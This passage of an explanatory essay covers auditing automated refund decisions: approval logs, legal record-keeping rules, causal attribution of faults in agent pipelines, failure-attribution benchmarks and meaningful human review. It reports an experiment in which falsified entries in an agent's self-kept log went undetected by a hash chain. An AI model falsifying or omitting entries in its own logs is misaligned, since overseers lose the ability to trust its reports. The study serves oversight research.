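**An approval has to be tied to a specific action.** R4 sends a buyer's third claim to a person for approval. If the log contains only "approved, 14:02" and the system pays $600 instead of $60, nobody can tell which amount the person approved. The approval has to name the payee and the amount, and something other than the system that needed the approval has to record it. Even then, the record doesn't show that the person understood the case.

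Auditors need to check whether a log is complete separately from whether anyone has tampered with it. Signatures and hash chains can show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that the log ever contained every event. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

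The proofs behind these conditions assume that the audited organisation may leave actions out but never invents them, and that outside writers are accurate. The fabrications in that experiment show that a log can also contain things that never happened, so the auditor should check each log for entries missing from the other.

### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. The auditable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, a signed-in person must first approve a grant, meaning a permission from an authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The auditor meets five situations:

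- The agent's settings include an approval step. Settings don't record emails, so on this evidence alone the claim is undecidable.
- The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. This email complied.
- Another email went to a press address. The agent's chat interface recorded a user's confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no grant. The email violated the policy, which contradicts the claim about March.
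- A storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour in which a further email went out. A grant may have existed, so that email is undecidable.
- The agent's signed log verifies perfectly and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. A person could have sent the extra one from the same account, so it is undecidable too.

The press email shows why it matters to write the claim down first. The user apparently clicked "confirm", and the firm could say afterwards that this was what it meant by approval if the written policy didn't rule that out. But this is a teaching example, and nobody has yet measured how often auditors reach the right verdict with the method.

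### An audit trail for changes and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a design for an audit log. Small add-ons to the software for training, deploying and running a model write an entry whenever something relevant happens. When someone approves a release, waives a normal control or vouches for a licence, the same log records who made the decision, the reason, what it applies to and any limits on it.

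Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment, the details, and the hashes that link it to the previous entry. An auditor can then select one deployment and read its history in order. Organisations that won't share their logs can exchange signed references to particular entries and a few harmless details, such as the model version. That would suit a marketplace and its software supplier.

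If the lamp's seller was charged by default, such a trail could show who chose that setting and who approved it. It would be less help in finding out how the model interpreted the packing photo. It mostly records the model's training, release and monitoring, and it reduces individual requests largely to hashes and metadata to protect privacy. Nian and colleagues point out that it has no entries for an agent's handoffs or tool calls. A refund system therefore needs this trail to track changes and a separate record of the steps in each case.

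The accompanying prototype keeps a plain hash chain in a text file. Anyone who can write to that file can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the most recent entries, and the chain will still verify. The full design allows for signatures and for storing hashes with an outside service. A marketplace that might have to defend its log in a dispute with a seller should treat an outside copy of the latest hash as essential.

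### Why agents leave less evidence than rule engines

How much extra logging an organisation needs depends on its software. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) rates four kinds of system on six types of evidence: the context of a decision, its logic, its thresholds, signs of its quality, any override or escalation, and reliable timing. The last column shows the share of this evidence that each system produces without additional tools.

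| System | Produced by design | Needs extra tools | Unavailable | Share by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Learned model combined with rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Several agents that delegate to each other | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |

These scores are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The order stays the same if evidence that needs extra tools counts as half, which gives 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. Adding rules to a model improves the record more than adding a reviewer does, because rules leave explicit thresholds and a reviewer may leave only a ticked box.

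The rule engine's score is somewhat flattering. Under R3, its log would show that `badly_packed` was true, but not how anyone had established that.

The zero applies only to systems in which agents split up a task and pass parts of it on, so it doesn't apply to a refund system that runs one model through a fixed series of steps. The marketplace can also move R1 and R4 into code, which leaves a clear record of both, and use the model only for the photographs.

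Even a complete record contains only what the system received. In Solozobov's example, a fraud detector works from out-of-date transaction data, but its logs look entirely normal. If the courier's feed gives the wrong delivery time, the marketplace's log will show R1 correctly applied to the wrong time, and only the courier's own records would reveal the error.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

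Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes these logs must serve, including identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Commission's proposal to delay the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

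According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers, the Act's term for developers, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Data-protection law can change that period. The appliedAI Institute describes the same six-month minimum for deployers. Six months is short for someone who has to discover a problem first. An applicant turned down in January who learns in September that the employer's software was faulty may find that the logs have been deleted.

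The Colorado General Assembly's act requires deployers and developers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years, counted from the decision for a deployer and from the creation of the record for a developer. For deployers, the act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. It doesn't mention the inputs, steps or output of an individual decision. A deployer could perhaps show compliance with some duties by keeping version numbers and copies of its notices, but those would not let anyone check whether a particular refusal was right. The deployer would need more records to show that a person properly reviewed a case, because under the act the reviewer is expected to consider the primary evidence.

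Article 12 leaves a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues observe that it requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Neither law covers the lamp, so the marketplace has to decide which records to keep.

### How much to keep

The missing-field proposition might seem to favour logging everything, but it only requires the fields that the rules depend on. For the refund policy, these are:

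| Rule | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| R1 | The times of delivery and claim, and where the delivery time came from |
| R2 | The value of the claim, the photo or its hash, and the model's description of the photo |
| R3 | The packing photos, the finding on the cause, the payer, and the step or setting that chose the payer |
| R4 | The number of earlier claims at the time, who decided, and exactly what that person approved |
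| R5 | The notice as sent, and the output it was based on |

The record of each case must also include the versions of the policy, prompt and model. A full copy of the chat would preserve the buyer's remarks about a family illness, which the record doesn't need.

Storing photos costs less than protecting and searching them. Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 claims a week, each with three 3-megabyte photos. Three years of photos would take up about 14 terabytes and cost roughly $280 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Photos of broken lamps also show people's homes, and anyone who breaks into the archive gets all of them. European data-protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* adds that detailed logs can become a way to watch workers, and recommends logging who reads the logs too.

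Hashes solve part of this problem. The marketplace could delete a photo and keep its hash, but the auditor would then need the buyer to have kept the original. Hashing also protects short data such as phone numbers poorly, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Auditors can use a record limited to the rules only to answer questions that someone thought of in advance. If the system has a hidden bias against new accounts, an auditor can discover it only by rerunning complete files, including facts that no rule mentions. The marketplace also needs to rerun complete files if it adopts a new rule in December and wants to check earlier cases against it.

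A reasonable compromise is for the marketplace to vary how much detail it keeps and for how long, along the lines of the lightweight, sampled and full records in Solozobov's scheme. It could keep complete files until the deadline for appeals, then reduce most of them to the fields in the table. It could keep a random sample of complete files for longer, including both approvals and refusals so that an auditor can compare them. The sample would reveal a widespread fault but would seldom include the case that a customer later disputes. The marketplace should therefore tell people how long it keeps their files, and suspend a file's deletion as soon as anyone involved disputes the decision.

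## Tracing a wrong decision to the part that caused it

When the lamp's seller asks who is responsible for the $60 charge, the question can mean three things:

- Who was at fault for the broken lamp: the buyer, the seller or the courier?
- Which component of the refund system caused the charge?
- Which person or organisation has to answer for it?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Even if the seller packed the lamp badly, the marketplace would still have to explain why its system made the charge without evidence. Finding the component that caused the error takes a log of the steps and usually some reruns, while who has to answer for it depends on contracts and the law.

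H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using an invented sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain had role responsibility for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was a duty of his position. He claimed that winter storms were responsible for the loss, which is the causal sense and can apply to things that have no duties. The courts held him liable, so he had to accept punishment and pay compensation. People could also blame him morally if he could understand and control what he did.

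Software can be causally responsible, like the storm. Its designers may also have given it a job, but nobody can collect $60 from it, and blaming it is no use. The employee in charge of the payment settings has role responsibility for them even when nothing goes wrong. The marketplace may be liable to the seller even if none of its staff deserve blame. An audit report that calls the model "responsible" for a charge should therefore specify the causal sense, or readers may conclude that no person or company has to answer for the charge.

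### When correcting one fault changes nothing

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748 and describes how it fails when two causes are each sufficient. If lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, then neither counts as a cause under the test, because the other would have started the fire anyway.

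The lamp's charge could have the same structure. Suppose that the marketplace had kept a full log, and that it showed three faults:

- The image reader reported thin padding, although the seller's photo shows plenty.
- The rule step, which charges the seller if there is a report of thin padding, also had a default that charges the seller whenever the courier has sent no photo.
- The verifier, whose job was to look at the photo again and block unsupported charges, let this one through.

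If the image reader had described the photo correctly, the default would still have charged the seller. If the default had been off, the false report would have led to the same charge. Neither fault passes the but-for test, although correcting both would have prevented the charge. Only the verifier's failure passes, because the seller would not have been charged if the verifier had worked.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by first writing the system as equations that show how each event depends on others. Here one equation is enough:

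charge = (misreading or default) and verifier's miss

A fault then counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it in the actual situation, or would depend on it if something else were changed. The charge would depend on the misreading if the default were switched off, and on the default if the photo were read correctly, so both are causes. The verifier's miss is also a cause.

Allowing other changes could make almost anything a cause, so the definition adds a restriction. Roughly, the fault must still produce the outcome after those changes, even if the steps between the fault and the outcome keep their actual values. Halpern illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later but never hit it, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

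The default would be in Billy's position if the rule step used it only when there was no report about the padding. The false report would then have caused the charge, and the default would have played no part. An auditor needs a log entry that shows whether the default ran in order to tell these two versions apart. The marketplace would have to fix the default in either case, because it would start charging sellers by itself once the image reader worked properly.

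### How much each fault mattered

Under this definition, a fault either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this fault alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. For the lamp, assuming that the false report and the default were each enough for the charge, the degrees are:

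| Fault | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader misread the photo | 1 (default switched off) | 1/2 |
| Rule step had the default | 1 (photo read correctly) | 1/2 |
| Verifier missed the error | 0 | 1 |

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But these degrees add up to 2, so the marketplace could not use them as shares to divide $60 among its suppliers.

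*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also objects that the degree depends only on the smallest group of changes that includes a given component, and ignores how many such groups the component belongs to. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. In the lamp example, the three components can be repaired in six different orders. Repairing the verifier is the step that stops the charge in four of them, and repairing each of the others is that step in one. The values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which do add up to 1. They still measure only how much each repair would have helped, so a supplier with a value of 2/3 could owe nothing under its contract.

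Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose an engineer switched on the default with good reason to think that couriers send a photo in 99% of cases. The engineer's degree of blame for a wrong charge in any one case is at most 0.01. If the engineer should have known that couriers send nothing in 40% of cases, the degree of blame could be as high as 0.4. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter for moral judgment.

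### Testing a cause by rerunning the system

The lamp's equation is known only because the case is invented, and in a real system an auditor has to find out what depends on what. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader can't tell from a finished log alone what caused a failure and what merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the system to the moment in question, changing only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and letting the same system continue.

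For the lamp, the auditor would restore the case to the moment after the image reader's report and continue it several times in each of four ways: unchanged, with the report corrected, with the default off, and with both changes. Only making both changes would stop the charge. An auditor who tried one change at a time would wrongly clear both components, just as single changes would have failed to explain System B's refusal in the test of stated reasons. Further runs with a working verifier would show that the verifier alone could have stopped the charge.

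Restoring a system exactly is hard because a snapshot can leave out part of its state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from each using a fixed script instead of a language model. Some of the environment's tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its random number sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

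An auditor should therefore check that an unedited rerun matches the original log before trusting any edited rerun. The final outcome was the same in all of these runs, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Exact replay may be impossible if another company hosts the model. The auditor can then compare how often the charge occurs with and without each change, though this gives less certainty about the original case.

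### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Reruns take time, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the fault by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

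In this benchmark, an error is decisive if it is the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This but-for test gives no clear answer for the lamp with all three faults. If the later steps merely respond to the correction, only correcting the verifier prevents the charge. But under the paper's definition, later actions are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that adjustment removes the later faults, correcting the image reader is enough, and its error is decisive because it came first.

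Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table shows how often it was right when it was also given the correct answer to the agents' task. Software assembled one group of agent teams, and people designed the other system.

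| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both groups, with and without the correct answer, reading the whole log was the best method for naming the agent, with a score of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was the best for naming the step, with 14.2%. For the automatic teams, reading the whole log found the right step less often than random choice. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

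The methods did better on the collection as a whole. For the hand-designed system, all three identified the agent that caused the most failures. A marketplace could therefore use such a judge on a thousand disputed charges to decide which component to inspect first, but should not rely on it to explain one seller's charge.

### What improved in 2026

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full inputs, the agents' settings and the tool calls, and software for running each case again. These are the results for a GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer or the test results:

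| What the judge had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The missing inputs mattered most. When the judge had the settings but not the inputs, it found the right step in 19% of cases. A marketplace should therefore store what each component received as well as what it wrote. For example, if the verifier approved the charge, the log needs to show whether the verifier received the photo or only the image reader's description.

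Reruns added less than one might expect, perhaps because they were short. The judge proposed up to three suspects, corrected each one and watched only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because longer runs drift for reasons unrelated to the correction. The reruns therefore tested whether a correction improved those three steps, not whether it would have prevented the failure.

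Early errors can also be hard to find. In one of the three systems, the judge found 52% of the faults that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A misread photo comes early in a refund case, and its effect may not show until the seller complains.

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, changed the order of the search by identifying the error before looking for the agent responsible. For each error on a list, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", their method checks whether the whole log supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. On Aegis-Bench, a collection of failures labelled by agent and type of error, this raised a small Qwen model's F1 score from 15.0 to 25.1 for naming the error and from 27.6 to 47.9 for naming the agent.

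However, the score for matching the right agent to the right error rose only from 5.0 to 5.9, and stayed at about 12 in the best version after extra training. The method sometimes made agents harder to identify on Who&When, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 55.6 to 43.3. Checking errors first seems useful for finding what went wrong, but much less useful for identifying the component that caused it.

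Training on labelled failures produced the highest accuracy. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 3,208 failed runs from coding, mathematics and general tasks. The model represents each step together with the steps around it and the agent that took it. On 790 test runs from the same collection, it identified the right agent in 81.0% and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 75.2% and 52.7% for the best earlier method.

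ASCon's accuracy dropped to 45.7% and 20.1% on Who&When, where it had no further training. It was more useful there as an aid to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of cases by itself and in 43.5% with ASCon's suggestions. A marketplace that wants such a tool should expect to label several hundred of its own failures, if only to measure how well the tool works on refunds.

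### What the labels are worth

Some benchmarks create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 runs made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. The inserted error therefore passes the but-for test. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that inserting errors can leave traces. In one part of the collection, no reasoning followed the faulty step, so a program that always picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A high score on inserted errors may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on natural ones. The collection used to train and test ASCon also includes inserted errors, which may partly explain ASCon's lower accuracy elsewhere.

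Many natural failures have no decisive step, meaning a step after which the remaining correct actions can no longer produce the required result. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked 596 failed runs and found such a step in only 66. It was present in 36.4% of the failed runs on airline tasks and 2.3% of those on retail tasks. In the other runs, success was still possible when the agent stopped.

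Refund systems can fail in this way too. An agent that never asks for a photo of the box has handled the case badly, but there may be no particular step where it went wrong. A judge that has to name a step will name one anyway. An audit tool should therefore allow "no single step" as an answer, just as an auditor of policy consistency needs to allow "undecidable".

### Blaming the verifier

TraceElephant labels the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable as the decisive one. If a later component is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, failure is not yet inevitable when the mistake occurs, so the label goes to the step where that component misses it. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, so the verifier's step is labeled decisive.

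In the lamp example with the default switched off, the image reader misreads the photo and the verifier misses the error. Correcting either would have prevented the charge, so both pass the but-for test and tie with a degree of responsibility of 1. Given the same log and the same account of what happened, TraceElephant's rule would pick the verifier, while Who&When's would pick the image reader because its error came first.

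TraceElephant's choice depends on the components' duties as well as on causation. The charge could still have been stopped until the verifier acted, but any later component that might have noticed the problem could also have stopped it. For example, a language model that sends the payment could conceivably look at the photo and refuse. Counting every such possibility would move the label to the last step of nearly every run. The rule therefore counts only components that have a duty to check. Causal facts determine which components could have made a difference, and duties determine which of those gets the label. In Hart's terms, the label combines causal responsibility with role responsibility.

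Some theories of causation take duties into account. Halpern discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to Billy forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, but few people would call their inaction a cause of his illness. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are, and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. What is normal can depend on frequency, morality or convention.

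This supports treating the verifier's miss as a cause and ignoring the payment model's failure to intervene. It doesn't support dropping the image reader, which is also supposed to describe photos correctly, so the image reader and the verifier both remain causes. The benchmark names only one because its format requires a single answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises most attribution methods for this simplification.

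A single label can also lead a developer to repair the wrong part. Suppose a developer adds a verifier to a system whose image reader misreads one photo in ten. Under TraceElephant's rule, far fewer failures would be attributed to the image reader, although it would misread as many photos as before. Going by those counts, the developer would work on the verifier, even though improving the image reader might be cheaper.

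The rule also assumes that the verifier could have caught the error. If it received only the text "padding too thin", without the photo, it had nothing to check the text against, and the charge was already inevitable once the image reader wrote that text. Whoever designed a verifier that couldn't check the photo would then be partly at fault. An auditor should report where the error began, which later checks should have caught it, and whether those checks had the information and the power to do so. This matters even more when the check is a person. If the marketplace replaced its verifier with a clerk who had 20 seconds per case, the clerk would be at fault under TraceElephant's rule for every misread photo that got through.

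## When a human reviewer counts

A clerk with 20 seconds per case might click "approve" on every charge the refund system proposes. The log would show a human approval for the lamp, and the marketplace could tell the seller that a person made the decision. Whether that is true depends on what the clerk did and was free to do.

Colorado's act has an unusually exact definition to start from. For the Colorado General Assembly, meaningful human review requires a reviewer who:

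- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in how to conduct the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand that output, including its intended use, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

An auditor can check the reviewer's authority and training from documents, but has to look at how the reviewer works to check the other conditions. The word "available" leaves a gap, because a review may still qualify even if the marketplace deletes the packing photos before the reviewer can consider them. The definition also omits working time and protection from punishment, so these count only if they affect a listed condition. Even where review is commercially reasonable, a deployer has to provide it only when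 someone asks for it after an adverse decision.

### Too little time, too little evidence, too much risk

Twenty seconds is enough to check R1, because the clerk only has to compare two times. For R3, the clerk has to open the seller's photo, look for padding, read the messages and notice that nobody photographed the delivered box. Few people could do that in 20 seconds, so the approval fails on primary evidence even if the clerk has full authority. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), sensibly sets no minimum time, because the time needed depends on the decision.

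A clerk who sees only the model's summary couldn't catch a false description, even with more time, just as a verifier can't check a description of a photo it never receives. The summary is part of the output under review, so the clerk needs to see the primary evidence. A summary can still help a reviewer find the right page in a long benefits file, provided the reviewer then reads that page.

A reviewer may also have formal authority but be afraid to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes staff at Poland's public employment offices, whose handbook warned that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer told them not to correct the algorithm's results because the ministry would check, and staff rarely corrected them. These staff arguably met Colorado's condition on authority, but people who expect punishment for disagreeing are likely to default to the output, which breaks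 another condition. The marketplace needs to record overrides because an auditor will want them, but it can make overriding less risky for reviewers by also asking for reasons in a sample of approvals.

### Agreeing with a model that is usually right

A harder case is the reviewer who reads every file properly but nearly always agrees with the model because it is nearly always right. Suppose the model's yes-or-no recommendations are right 97% of the time, the reviewer alone would be right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 12.4% of cases, and the model will be right in 78% of those. If the reviewer overrode the model at every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 97% to 90%.

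A reviewer can therefore reasonably treat the recommendation as evidence. Defaulting to it is different, because then nothing in the file could change the result. A clerk who approves 99% of charges isn't defaulting if they would stop one where the seller's photo clearly shows thick padding. An auditor can't tell this from the agreement rate, so they have to test the clerk with wrong recommendations.

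Review can improve on the model if the reviewer decides before seeing its recommendation and a second person settles the disagreements. If that second person is also right 90% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent of each other and of the model's, about 1.5% of the final decisions will be wrong, half the model's error rate. The gain in practice would be smaller, because a blurred photo can mislead both people and models. Someone also has to read every file in full, which uses up much of the saving from automation.

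### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the privacy supervisor for the EU's own institutions, cites a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

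| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group usually gave the wrong answer when the suggestion was wrong.

Advice from language models has similar effects. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Training didn't fully protect the doctors, though the trial had no untrained group to show how much it helped. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the result doesn't depend much on the model's quality, even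 though stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how simulated AI recommendations affected the hiring choices of 528 people. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. The résumés were of similar quality, so participants had little reason to go against the recommendations, and might have done so more if the favoured applicants had been plainly worse.

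Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), people followed an algorithm no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. But someone who loses a claim because a reviewer deferred is just as badly off whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

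### Health insurers

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out treatments that didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. If the report is right, the doctors had authority and medical training but considered no primary evidence. Cigna replied that the software only matches codes and doesn't deny anyone care, because it runs after treatment.

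Patients in California sued Cigna that July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including the argument that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true without testing them.

The case against UnitedHealth also concerns pressure on staff. UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the prediction, and that those who didn't risked discipline. Patients' families sued that month. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract. In September, Potter (2026) reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit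 Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the suit had forced the company to hand over internal information. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

The 90% error rate alleged in the suit, its best-known claim, is the share of appealed denials that patients won. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If that is right, about 998 of every 1,000 denials are never appealed, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be much lower than 90%. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten should still recheck a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

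UnitedHealth's patients were in Medicare Advantage, a programme of private plans for older and disabled Americans. Federal rules require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before such a plan issues it. Guidance from 2024 allows software to assist, but the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act similarly requires a qualified provider to review and decide such denials, according to BriefGlance's *Human Review*. Colorado's act exempts most health insurers, so its definition offers these patients little.

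Rules about reviewers' qualifications don't govern how they make decisions. A licensed doctor who rejects fifty requests with one click can still satisfy such a rule. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 also requires the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment.

### Uber's suspended drivers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. It has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. The ban doesn't apply if a person genuinely reviews the decision before it takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a company may decide automatically but must provide human intervention afterwards if the person affected asks for it. A $60 charge is probably too small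 to count as a significant effect, but suspending someone who makes a living on the marketplace would count.

Uber received the largest penalty for breaking this rule. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, on behalf of drivers, eventually 171 of them. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

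The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were blocked. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, which broke Article 13, and it has since stopped both practices. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the main finding, that the automated decision-making was unlawful, to "the complete absence of human intervention".

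Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because low ratings led to the removal of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

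The point about brief suspensions seems relevant mainly to the size of the fine. A driver loses income as soon as the account closes, and a person who looks at the case the next day did not make the decision to close it. The figure of 126 excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it can't show how many drivers lost work. The company and the authority disagree about the facts of the permanent removals, and records of the individual reviews should settle that. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

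The decision gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because the authority found no human review. An Amsterdam appeal court dealt with that question in April 2023, in a case four drivers brought after Uber removed them for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's software had flagged the drivers and two employees were then supposed to analyse the other facts. For three of the drivers, Uber couldn't explain how the employees had influenced the result, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. Fountain Court reports that the court considered these reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the removal, and the court accepted that a person had been involved.

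An interview can be a formality too, but it gives the reviewer facts the software didn't have. The court also expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed. A marketplace in the same position would need a record of both the clerk's name and what the clerk looked at.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article. According to PPC Land, the new text would let a company decide automatically even where a person could have made the decision.

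### Dismissal and discipline in California

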